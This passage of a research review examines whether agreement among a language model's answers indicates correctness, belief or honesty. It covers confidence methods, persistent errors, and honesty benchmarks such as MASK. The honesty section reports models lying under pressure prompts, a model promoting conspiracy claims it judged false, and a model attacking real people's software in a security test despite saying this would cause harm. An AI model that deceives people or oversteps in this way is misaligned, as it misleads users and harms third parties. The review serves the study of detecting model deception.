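On PAWS-X, the model was wrong on 24% of the German translations. If its errors in the two languages had been unrelated, it would have repeated about 24% of its wrong English answers in German, but it repeated 67%. The shared errors could have come from a single representation of what the sentences meant, or from judging sentences by how many words they share. Many PAWS-X pairs use nearly the same words in a different order to say different things, and translation preserves most of this overlap, so a model that relied on it would make the same mistakes in both languages.

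Ohmer and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the table. They infer that the model derived some of its right answers separately in each language, because it repeated right answers more often than wrong ones. They add that the wrong answers weren't random, since the model nearly always repeated them in English. However, they sampled at a temperature of 0.25, which makes answers more consistent even when the model is uncertain. A split of 76% to 24% at temperature 1 becomes 99% to 1% at 0.25, enough for two runs to agree 98% of the time. If the model assigned lower probability to its wrong answers than to its right ones, a change of language could have flipped more of the wrong ones, even if both languages shared a single representation.

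GPT-3.5's scores in the 2024 study give more direct evidence that it stored some facts separately by language. It was generally better at giving writers' birth years and companies' headquarters when the language of the question matched the country. On Dutch writers, it scored almost 4 points higher in Dutch than its average across all five languages. This supports the claim that matching right answers can have separate origins. Ohmer and colleagues also accept that even perfect consistency wouldn't prove that a model relies on a shared meaning, because it might have mastered each form separately.

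A single representation doesn't have to be a belief about the proposition. A model might represent the Matterhorn's fame once and use it to answer questions about height in every language. Agreement on the Matterhorn, the wrong answer, is therefore less informative than agreement on the Weisshorn, which is higher. Suppose a model that relied on fame would name the Matterhorn as the higher mountain 90% of the time. If a model named the Matterhorn in both English and Italian, the ratio in favour of a single representation would be 1.1. If it named the Weisshorn both times, the ratio would be 10, and fame would be an unlikely explanation.

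## Agreement as a measure of confidence

Most people who measure a model's agreement with itself want to know whether to trust an unchecked answer, rather than what the model believes. They turn agreement into a confidence score and judge the score by how well it predicts correct answers. The methods differ mainly in what they change between answers, and each misses errors that the model repeats despite that change.

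### Resampling one wording

The simplest method is to take a vote among repeated answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models reason through the same problem 40 times and kept the most common final answer. With Google's PaLM, this raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Other researchers have since used the winning answer's share of the votes as a confidence score.

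Voting works if correct reasoning tends to lead to one answer while mistakes lead to many different ones. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40% of the time. If the other 60% is spread evenly over six wrong answers, a vote among 40 samples will almost always pick the right one. If all 60% goes to a single wrong answer, the vote will be wrong about nine times in ten.

Votes are easy to count when the answers are numbers or letters, but free-form answers can differ in wording and still agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this in three steps. They sample about ten answers, group the ones that mean the same thing, and calculate how spread out the groups are. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other, given the question, and another language model makes that judgement. The score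 is

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. When the model's probabilities aren't available, researchers can use each group's share of the sampled answers. Suppose a model gives these five answers when asked who first climbed the Weisshorn:

1. John Tyndall.
2. It was John Tyndall.
3. The first person to climb it was John Tyndall.
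4. Edward Whymper.
5. Leslie Stephen.

The three groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or 0.95. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 1.61 if they all had different meanings. Comparing the exact words would give 1.61, because no two answers are worded identically.

Researchers often test a confidence score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording.

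If all five answers had been "Edward Whymper", the entropy would also have been 0, even though Tyndall was the first to climb the mountain. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. They say it doesn't catch mistakes that a model learned from its training data, systematic faults in its reasoning, or lies that training has rewarded.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, apply the same idea to longer texts. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, then write each one 20 more times. One version of the method prompts a language model to judge whether each of the 20 new passages supports a given sentence in the original. "Yes" counts as 0, "No" as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score. For example, if 15 of the 20 passages don't support a sentence about someone's birthplace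 and the other five do, the sentence scores 0.75 and the birthplace is probably invented. The method assumes that invented details change from one passage to the next.

All three methods vary only the random sampling and keep the wording the same, so anything in the question that leads the model to a wrong answer can do so in every sample.

### Changing the wording, the model or the context

Rewording the question exposes some of these errors. Wu and colleagues test a version of this method that Gwenyth Portillo Wightman, Alexandra Delucia and Mark Dredze proposed in 2023. They have a model answer several paraphrases of a question and use the share of answer pairs that agree as the confidence score. For longer replies, they measure how similar the answers are in meaning instead of checking for exact agreement.

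*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) also uses a second model. It illustrates the method with the question "Is 3691 a prime number?" The tested model answered "No" every time, claiming that 3691 was divisible by 7 and 13 or by 7 and 19. Resampling would have made this answer look certain. But when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?", the same model correctly answered "Yes".

SAC3 compares the original answer with three other sets of answers: the same model's answers to the rewordings, a second model's answers to the original question, and the second model's answers to the rewordings. It compares questions and answers together, because "No" to "Is it prime?" agrees with "Yes" to "Does it have other factors?" Each set gets a score equal to the share of its answers that contradict the original one, and the total is

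total = first model on rewordings + λ × (second model on original + second model on rewordings)

Totals range from 0 to 3 with the usual weight of λ = 1. The answer about 3691 would score 3 if all the other answers were "Yes".

SAC3 reached AUROCs of 0.994 and 0.970 on two sets of yes/no questions, but one of these sets is a poor test. It only asks whether prime numbers are prime, so the right answer is always "Yes" and the false answers that SAC3 has to detect are always "No". A model strongly biased towards "Yes" would contradict every false answer and score perfectly without knowing anything about primes. The results on two sets of open questions are more convincing. SAC3 scored 0.880 and 0.772, which was 14 and 7 points higher than resampling.

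Wu and colleagues' own method, Cross-Contextual Consistency or C3, leaves the question exactly as it was and puts a neutral sentence about the same topic in front of it. For example, they precede a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019 with "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career." They sample 30 answers to the original question and 30 with various neutral sentences, then measure how much the distribution of answers has changed. If p(a) is the share of the original answers that are a, and q(a) is its share after neutral sentences, their formula is approximately

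C3 = 1 − ½ × Σ (p(a) − q(a))²

Suppose a model always names Tyndall as the first climber of the Weisshorn when asked directly. If it names Tyndall 60% of the time and Whymper 40% when neutral sentences precede the question, the score is 1 − ½ × (0.16 + 0.16), or 0.84. If it always names Whymper after those sentences, the score is 0.

The methods vary different facets of the measurement, so they miss different errors:

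| Method | What changes between answers | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT | Random sampling | Any that the wording, format or training produces every time |
| Agreement across paraphrases | Wording and sampling | Those caused by cues in every wording, such as a name or the order of options |
| SAC3 | Wording, sampling and model | Those that both models make under every wording |
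| C3 | Preceding context and sampling | Those caused by the question itself, which stays word for word the same |

None of them would detect a mistake that the model makes whenever anyone asks about the subject.

### Does neutral context reveal more than rewording?

Wu and colleagues compared C3 with three other methods on six benchmarks, using 16 models from four companies, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the self-report method, the model simply states its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. The table gives the average AUROC for each method:

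| Benchmark | Resampling | Paraphrasing | Self-report | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 | 0.917 |
| MMLU statistics (school exam) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 | 0.847 |
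| SimpleQA (difficult facts) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 | 0.823 |

C3 came first on all six, beating resampling by between 1.5 and 8 points. Paraphrasing came slightly below resampling on all six, although it takes more work. On the statistics exam, C3 beat resampling for 12 of the 16 models and lost for the other four.

The researchers also measured calibration error. They grouped questions with similar confidence scores, took the gap between the average score and the accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. On SimpleQA the error was 0.78 for self-report, 0.41 for paraphrasing, 0.39 for resampling and 0.17 for C3.

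The calibration error of 0.17 is hard to reconcile with the formula. C3 measures how much the answers change, not how scattered they are. A model that gives 30 different guesses before the neutral sentences and 30 different guesses after them scores close to 1, so C3 scores should be far too high on questions that make models guess. The models appear to have answered only about 15% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so an error of 0.17 would require an average C3 score of at most about 0.32. The formula gives a score that low only if the model mostly gives one answer before the neutral sentences and mostly gives a different one after them. The resampling results imply that the original answers agreed with one another too little for this to be typical. The researchers may have rescaled the scores before calculating the error.

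A simpler version of C3 avoids the problem by scoring the chance that an answer to the original question matches an answer given after a neutral sentence, so scattered guesses score low. Its calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.16 and its AUROC was 0.813, a little below the main version's but above resampling's.

Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons why adding neutral context might reveal more than rewording the question. One is that some paraphrases change the question's meaning, while neutral context leaves the question unchanged. But faulty paraphrases would also have reduced agreement on SimpleQA, which should have improved calibration because most answers were wrong. Paraphrasing was slightly worse calibrated than resampling on SimpleQA, so faulty paraphrases can't be the whole explanation.

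The other reason is that a model can repeat a wrong answer when the question is only reworded. A paraphrase asks for the same thing in similar terms, so it may trigger the same mistaken association. An added sentence gives the model different context, which may be enough to change an answer that has little support. The sentence doesn't have to be relevant. When random text from the web was used instead, AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.801, between the figures for resampling and the standard version of C3.

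However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of context, because it also changes the scoring formula. It scores paraphrases by how well their answers agree with one another, but scores neutral contexts by how well their answers match the answers to the original question. Applying C3's formula to the paraphrases would show how much of C3's advantage comes from the context rather than the formula.

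C3 also leaves some errors untouched. Wu and colleagues call a question "biased" if models give it a stable but wrong answer, and they found a sizeable cluster of these questions in the statistics exam.

### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such mistakes in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if the model gave an equivalent answer in all 15 further samples. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and general knowledge questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. So as models grow, a larger share of their errors are ones that resampling can't detect.

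The researchers then tested whether various methods could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The lower scores were almost guaranteed, because the researchers had selected the self-consistent errors for showing no disagreement. Their definition of self-consistency is also less strict than it sounds, because they sampled at a temperature of 0.5. If a model would give an answer 95% of the time at temperature 1, it has about a 96% chance of giving that answer 15 times in a row at 0.5.

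Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined how often high agreement goes with a wrong answer. Fifty-three members of a graduate computer science course had three OpenAI models answer questions 50 times each, for a total of 265,000 samples. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult four-option science questions, and from AIME, a mathematics competition. Across models and conditions, the rank correlation between agreement and having a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. These are some of the results on GPQA:

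| Model | Right overall | Cases with at least 80% agreement | Right in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers, but it was wrong in 48% of its high-agreement cases. Keeping only those cases would have raised its accuracy by four points, compared with 14 points for GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning.

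Some of the agreement depended on the position of the options. Ding reran 48 of the questions with the options in different orders. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order on 56% of these questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's did on only 35%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, regardless of its content, although it was correct on a quarter of the questions.

Ding's data have some weaknesses. Nobody recorded which versions of the models the students used, though in a small rerun with known versions, GPT-4.1 again gave more consistent answers than GPT-4.1 mini without being more accurate. The shuffling test was small. Some GPQA questions may also have the wrong answer marked as correct, in which case a model that always answered them correctly would be scored as consistently wrong.

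In the financial test by Zhang and colleagues, the high-agreement group contained 60% of the errors. The model gave exactly the same wrong answer to every variant in 77.7% of these errors, so the researchers describe most of them as deterministic. They also report that raising the agreement threshold from 0.5 to 1 barely helps, since it reduced the share of all cases that were consistent but wrong only from 7.2% to 5.05%.

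Both results depend heavily on how the study scored agreement. Each case had four answers, one to the original question and three to variants. On multiple-choice questions, a single differing answer lowers the score to 0.59, so every threshold between 0.6 and 1 selects the same unanimous cases. Of the 1,213 consistent errors, 942 (77.7%) were on multiple-choice questions, so the study's 77.7% figure appears to show the share of errors from multiple-choice questions rather than how persistent the errors were. The finding that most errors occurred in the high-agreement group doesn't depend on this.

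### Errors that models share

If different models made different mistakes, a second model could catch errors that the first repeats when resampled. The evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues looked at questions to which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. But Zhang and colleagues found 159 cases in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong, about 3.5 times as many as expected if the models' failures were unrelated.

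The second result could simply mean that some questions are difficult for every model. If two models make all their errors on the hardest fifth of a test, but err independently within that fifth, they will share five times as many errors as a calculation that ignores difficulty would predict. Ding also checked whether models chose the same wrong answer, which difficulty doesn't explain. Of the 15 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on ten, compared with about five expected from how often each model chose each letter. GPT-4.1 also matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten of 14 such questions and Claude Opus 4.7 on six of 12, although the last result could be chance.

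Tan and colleagues' figure is low partly because it counts questions that the other model answered correctly, while Ding considers only questions that both models got wrong. Open questions also have many possible wrong answers, while each GPQA question has three, some of which experts wrote to be tempting. A second model is therefore likely to be more useful for checking open answers than multiple-choice ones.

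### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Current models usually reason before they answer, but Ding's main experiment didn't include models trained to do this. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the effect of reasoning with two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without it. Switching the reasoning on or off leaves a model's weights unchanged, so differences in training can't explain the results. The models answered each question from five benchmarks eight times.

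Althoubi measured the collision, which is the share of pairs of wrong answers to the same question that match. Five wrong answers that split four to one have a collision of 0.6. If two match and the other three are all different, the collision is 0.1.

Reasoning raised the collision in all ten comparisons, one for each model on each benchmark. For the smaller model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on a set of mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. A model gets fewer questions wrong when it reasons, and the ones it still gets wrong might be those with an especially tempting wrong answer. To check for this, Althoubi compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Reasoning still raised the collision in all nine comparisons that had enough of these questions.

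Voting did not become less effective overall, although it should when errors are more alike. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, which left fewer questions on which the vote could go wrong. The share of questions that a model got right in fewer than half its samples fell from 37% to 14% on average. On the mathematics problems, voting removed about a quarter of the errors, both for models that reasoned and for models that didn't.

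Weighting each vote by another sign of confidence didn't help. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none reliably beat a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues got a similar result with PaLM, which scored 74.1% on school mathematics when they weighted each vote by the probability the model gave it.

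Multiple-choice questions also limit how well any such score can separate right answers from wrong ones, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Suppose a model guesses evenly among c options on some questions and answers the rest correctly. If its accuracy is A, the fraction it answers without guessing is K = (A − 1/c) / (1 − 1/c). Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of GPQA right, so under this assumption it answered only 18% of the questions without guessing, and more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Althoubi calculates that no confidence score based on the model's own output could then have an AUROC above 0.735, and agreement reached 0.605. The same problem may explain why every method in Wu and colleagues' comparison scored below 0.6 on the statistics exam, which also has four options.

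### What agreement is still good for

Agreement was still informative in the studies that document these failures. In Althoubi's within-model comparison, its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.96 in every setting, although it was slightly lower with reasoning on than off. In Zhang and colleagues' data, keeping only the answers with high agreement cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8% while discarding only about a tenth of the answers. This filtering could be well worth doing if the alternative is to accept every answer, but it would be dangerous to treat the remaining answers as checked.

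Measuring agreement can also save computation. Ding calculated that stopping once a consensus had formed would cut the number of samples by 60% on average without adding errors. This works even when the consensus is wrong, because further samples would mostly repeat it. But sending questions with low agreement to a larger model, GPT-4.1, did worse on GPQA than using GPT-4.1 mini for everything, because GPT-4.1 was no more accurate.

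These results suggest checking a small sample of the high-agreement answers by hand before relying on a threshold, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for every new subject area. An 80% threshold left an error rate of about 6% on their financial questions and 48% for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, so a threshold that works on one set of questions may not work on another.

### False beliefs and other consistent errors

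A consistent error is a failure when agreement is used to find true answers, but not necessarily when it is used to find beliefs, because false beliefs also produce consistent answers. Suppose a model's training data repeatedly gave the Matterhorn's height as 4,578 metres, 100 metres too high. The model might then wrongly say that the Weisshorn is lower in every wording and context, plan a climb accordingly, and change its answer when shown an accurate survey. This behaviour would be as good evidence of a stable belief as similar behaviour from a model that had the height right.

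Other consistent errors don't come from belief in the proposition. When Ding moved the options and GPT-4.1 changed its answer, its earlier agreement can't have come from a stable belief about the science. When it chose the same content in its new position, it may have held a belief or may have been responding to a cue in the content, such as a familiar term. Two models that make the same mistake could likewise have learned the same misconception or be following the same cue.

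Inconsistent answers may also reflect a stable but uncertain belief. A model that names Tyndall in six samples out of ten and Whymper in four may be moderately confident in Tyndall, and a person who was 60% sure could hold that opinion steadily. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats incompatible answers to a repeated question as a sign that the model has no stable belief. That is reasonable when the answers are scattered widely, but less so when they split as in this example.

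Tan and colleagues trained probes on models' internal activations to distinguish self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model keeps repeating, from correct answers. The probes achieved an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, far better than semantic entropy. But a probe can work without access to the model that gave the answers. For one set of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, a probe on that model's own activations scored 0.825. For the same questions and answers, a probe on a different model less than half the size scored 0.813, and one on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874. The probes may therefore be detecting which questions are difficult or which answers are implausible, rather than any doubt in the model that gave the answers.

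The method that best predicts correct answers may not be the best at detecting stable beliefs. Suppose a model has stable beliefs about 80 of 100 questions, with 70 beliefs true and ten false, and guesses on the other 20, getting five right. A perfect detector of stable belief would score the 80 high and the 20 low. Its AUROC for predicting correctness would be only 0.77, because it would give the ten false beliefs high scores and the five lucky guesses low ones. A method that also gave the false beliefs low scores would reach 0.97, but it would be a worse measure of belief.

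Wu and colleagues present C3 as a way to distinguish stable internal beliefs from superficial pattern matching, but they test it against correctness and factual accuracy. Its lead over paraphrasing therefore shows only that it is better at finding wrong answers. To support the claim about beliefs, they would need to check whether high scores predict how a model uses the same proposition in other contexts, including when the proposition is false.

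## Agreement as a test of honesty

Agreement among a model's answers to paraphrased questions can't by itself show that the model is honest, because honesty depends on whether those answers match what the model believes. A test of honesty therefore also needs to measure the belief in some way other than collecting more answers.

### How MASK compares statements with beliefs

MASK, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, questions a model first under pressure to lie and then again when it has no obvious reason to. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that someone take it as true. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and includes a human-written prompt that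 gives the model a motive to say something false. The prompt might ask for a press statement on behalf of someone the truth would embarrass.

The belief comes from separate, neutral conversations. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, describes the procedure for yes/no propositions:

1. Ask the direct question three times, for example whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths.
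2. If the answers differ, record that the model has no belief.
3. If they agree, ask two related questions once each.
4. If both answers fit the direct one, record it as the model's belief. Otherwise, record no belief.

The test omits the related questions for numerical propositions. A judge model then reads each reply and identifies the answer, if any, that the reply commits to. A phrase like "some people say" doesn't count as a commitment. Finally, a program compares S with B. Human labels for 150 examples matched the automated results 86.4% of the time.

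The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples on which the model lies. Evasive replies and missing beliefs therefore count in the model's favour, as Scale Labs acknowledges and the blog post *smarter models lie less* complains. Suppose two models each face 100 examples and never evade:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with a consistent belief | 90 | 50 |
| Beliefs contradicted under pressure | 36 | 30 |
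| Honesty score | 64% | 70% |
| Share of beliefs contradicted | 40% | 60% |

Model B scores better even though it contradicts its beliefs more readily, because it has fewer beliefs to contradict. The effect could be large in practice, since evasions and missing beliefs make up about 25% to 35% of responses.

### Belief or default answer?

The three direct questions use the same wording, so they measure self-consistency rather than paraphrase consistency. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) shows that a model can answer consistently under one prompt and still change its answers substantially under another. The study asked models for probabilities on four datasets, using two prompts that announced different scoring rules. A Llama model's probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.10 when the prompt stayed the same, but typically differed by 0.22 between the two prompts. Random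 sampling would produce a difference of at most about 0.14 (0.10 × √2), so the change of prompt must have affected the answers. For the GPT and DeepSeek models, the differences were between 0.07 and 0.11, which sampling could explain.

The related questions are a stricter check, but how strict depends on which answers they call for. Suppose a model has no belief and says "Yes" to any question with a probability of 90%. It gives three matching answers 73% of the time. If "Yes" is also the fitting answer to both related questions, the model passes the whole procedure 59% of the time. If one of them calls for "No", the pass rate falls to about 7%, so a balanced pair would catch most default answers of this kind. Any default answer that passes can be wrongly counted as a lie, because a model that drops it under pressure appears to contradict a belief it never held.

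*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* reports that 274 of the 1,000 public examples state the relevant fact in the prompt. For these, the benchmark assumes that the model believes the fact, without applying the agreement rule or any other check. This assumption is reasonable if the model has read the prompt correctly.

Ren and colleagues offer separate evidence that they are detecting lies. After GPT-4o answered a pressure prompt, they took it out of its assigned role and asked whether its statement had been true. Its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of the cases they had marked as honest or lying. This match rate is less impressive than it sounds because most of those cases were probably lies. GPT-4o lied on 44.5% of all examples, and if it evaded or had no belief on 25% to 35%, a model that always said its statement was false would have matched 59% to 68% of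 the labels. The follow-up is also another neutral question about the same proposition, so GPT-4o may have compared the statement with what it would now say, without any access to why it had made the statement.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found errors in the opposite direction. MASK checks one proposition per conversation, so it misses lies about anything else. In one example, it checked only whether a church's staff knew about rodents in the building. Another model that read the full conversations often found lies in ones MASK had labelled honest, though according to the paper, this matters less for comparing models' overall tendencies than for identifying individual lies.

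### Results since 2025

Among the ten models that Ren and colleagues highlighted, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Larger models also passed the belief check more often, which gave them more chances to lie. This could explain part of the negative correlation, though the overall pattern was similar when the researchers excluded cases with no belief.

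Later models complicate that trend. *smarter models lie less* found that more capable models tended to score higher on the leaderboard. Leaderboard scores had a correlation of 0.52 with results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and 0.47 with results on LiveBench, a mixed benchmark. In the replication, most of the seven newer models followed the original trend, but two were far more honest than their training compute would predict. These findings are compatible because ability and training compute are different measures, and developers can train for honesty.

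Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.1%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports the lowest score of any Claude model since Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to follow system prompts that told it to promote conspiracy theories, such as that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, it identified the claims as false but complied because it classed them as "low-harm".

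That reasoning is evidence of belief independent of the three repeated questions, and it makes a default answer an unlikely explanation. It is less clear whether the model lied. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that the speaker intends someone to accept, among other conditions. They built that intent into the scenarios but did not check for it in each reply. A model that writes a monologue about aliens for a user who asked for one has asserted something it doesn't believe, but it may not have tried to deceive anyone.

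### The consistent liar

MASK also assumes that a model tells the truth when nobody pressures it. Consider the liar from the original example, which believes the Matterhorn is the higher mountain but always asserts the opposite. If it lied in neutral conversations too, it would pass the belief check, give the same answer under pressure and count as honest. If a pressure prompt led it to reveal its belief, MASK would record that honest answer as a lie.

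Psychologists have found that consistency is also a poor guide to honesty in people. Around 2000, the Swedish psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall studied people who lied or told the truth in repeated interviews about the same events. The liars' accounts were about as consistent as the truth-tellers'. Granhag and Strömwall's explanation was that truth-tellers reconstruct the event from memory each time, so they add some details, forget others and correct themselves, while liars try to remember and repeat what they said last time. In another experiment, they separately questioned pairs of suspects about a shared alibi, and the lying pairs agreed with each other at least as well as the truthful ones.

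Aldert Vrij, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth, and colleagues found a way to disrupt this kind of agreement. In a 2009 experiment, some pairs of people had lunch together in a restaurant. Other pairs didn't have the lunch, but had time to prepare a story that they did. An interviewer then questioned each person alone. The liars' answers matched on questions they expected, such as what they had done in the restaurant. Their answers matched less well when the interviewer asked about the layout, including where they had sat, or asked them to draw it. The researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers by comparing partners' answers to these unexpected requests, with drawings working best. Guessing would have been right half the time.

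The method doesn't transfer directly to language models. Two human liars share only the story they have rehearsed, so they improvise differently when asked about anything else. Two conversations with the same model share all its weights, and at temperature 0 the model will invent the same details in both. A researcher who compared its drawings of an imaginary restaurant might find a perfect match. A conflict between the lie and an answer that the lie doesn't cover can still expose the model. If a user asked for the Matterhorn's height in a separate conversation about printing a poster, the model might give the figure it believes, 4,578 metres, which would contradict the lie by making the Matterhorn higher than the Weisshorn. A model instructed to keep all its figures consistent with the lie would avoid this mistake.

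### Trained answers about consciousness

A trained answer can be even harder to expose than a lie, particularly when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose one developer trains a model to deny being conscious and another trains a similar model to say that it might be. Each model could answer consistently when asked "Are you conscious?", "Is there anything it is like to be you?" and dozens of other wordings. Each could also stay consistent on opposite questions such as "Do you lack any inner experience?", because the training would probably cover them. If training would have produced the same answers whatever went on inside the models, the answers have a likelihood ratio of 1 and, like the reports of Olsson's worthless witnesses, provide no evidence however many of them agree.

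In automated interviews described in Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1, the model rated its own circumstances mildly positively, and its ratings were highly consistent across interviews. Yet the concern it expressed most often was that its self-reports might not be valid, because training might have taught it to answer positively. Training could also have produced that concern, so the concern doesn't settle whether the self-reports are valid. Anthropic was asking how the model felt about its situation rather than whether it was conscious, but the difficulty is the same.

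With the two mountains, a researcher could look for consequences, for instance by asking which one a climber should choose. Consciousness has no agreed equivalent, because researchers disagree about what a conscious model would do differently. One alternative is to study what causes the report. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan argued in 2025 that a model's report about itself counts as introspection only if the state it describes helps to cause it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this for a simpler kind of report the same year, by adding the activation pattern for a known concept, such as a particular word, to a model's internal activity and asking whether the model detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This suggests that some self-reports depend on internal states, but detecting a concept is very different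 from being conscious.

Comparing a model before and after it was trained to talk about itself could also help. If its answers reversed but little else about it changed, the new answers would most likely have come from the training, and their agreement would mostly show that the training had worked.

### Cross-examining a model

For ordinary facts, researchers can look for questions that a lie or script is unlikely to cover. The most indirect ones never mention the proposition. *Pander Score* (2026), a study of how far models defer to users, has a model write realistic requests whose best answer depends on how likely the tested model thinks a proposition is. A model that gives it a 25% chance should respond detectably differently from one that gives it 75%, perhaps by recommending another action or being more cautious. In the Weisshorn example, a user might ask for a route that saves the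 highest summit until last. This resembles Vrij's method, because the tested model sees only the request and has no obvious cue that it concerns the proposition. But a cautious reply might reflect a cautious style, so researchers also need to know how the model answers similar requests that don't depend on the proposition.

Other methods use a separate examiner. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues had one language model question another about the consequences of a claim and look for contradictions. They designed this to catch factual errors, and a contradiction alone doesn't show whether the second model was lying, confused or guessing. The same year, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues followed a suspected lie with a fixed list of unrelated yes/no questions and trained a simple classifier on the answers. The training examples came from GPT-3.5 following instructions to lie, but the classifier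 also worked on other models and other kinds of lies. It seems to rely on lying affecting a model's later answers, so it could miss a lie that leaves those answers unchanged.

Actions are a further check, because a model may act against what it says. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied why a model had tried to attack the software of real people during a security test. In recreations of the test, the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its direct answers alone would have been a misleading guide to what it would do. The mismatch doesn't prove that the model was lying, though, because during the attacks it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

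| Method | Who could still pass |
|---|---|
| Repeating the question | Any liar or script with a fixed answer |
| Related questions, as in MASK | A liar that works out the consequences of its lie |
| Requests that don't state the proposition, as in *Pander Score* | A liar that recognizes the connection |
| Asking outside the assigned role whether a statement was true | A liar whose motive remains |
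| Unrelated questions | A liar whose other answers stay normal |
| Watching what the model does | A liar that also acts on the lie |

Combining these methods makes lying harder, because the model has to keep more of its behaviour consistent with the lie. A model that asserted a proposition in every context, drew every consequence from it and always acted on it would meet most behavioural definitions of believing it. Evidence that it was lying could then come only from its internal workings.

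### Searching for truth inside the model

Burns and colleagues proposed a way to get such evidence in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. It doesn't need examples that people have labelled true or false, so it doesn't simply learn to copy human judgements.

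The researcher takes a question and appends each answer in turn, which gives a contrast pair:

- Is the Weisshorn higher than the Matterhorn? Yes
- Is the Weisshorn higher than the Matterhorn? No

The model reads both texts, and the researcher records its activations for each. A normalization step subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, to remove the obvious difference between the two groups. A probe, which is a small classifier, then turns each set of activations into a probability that the text is true. If p₁ is the probability for the first text and p₂ for the second, training adjusts the probe to minimize

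loss = (p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)²

averaged over all the pairs. The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. As *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains, the second is there to discourage the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which would satisfy the first term perfectly. These are some possible results for the pair about the Weisshorn:

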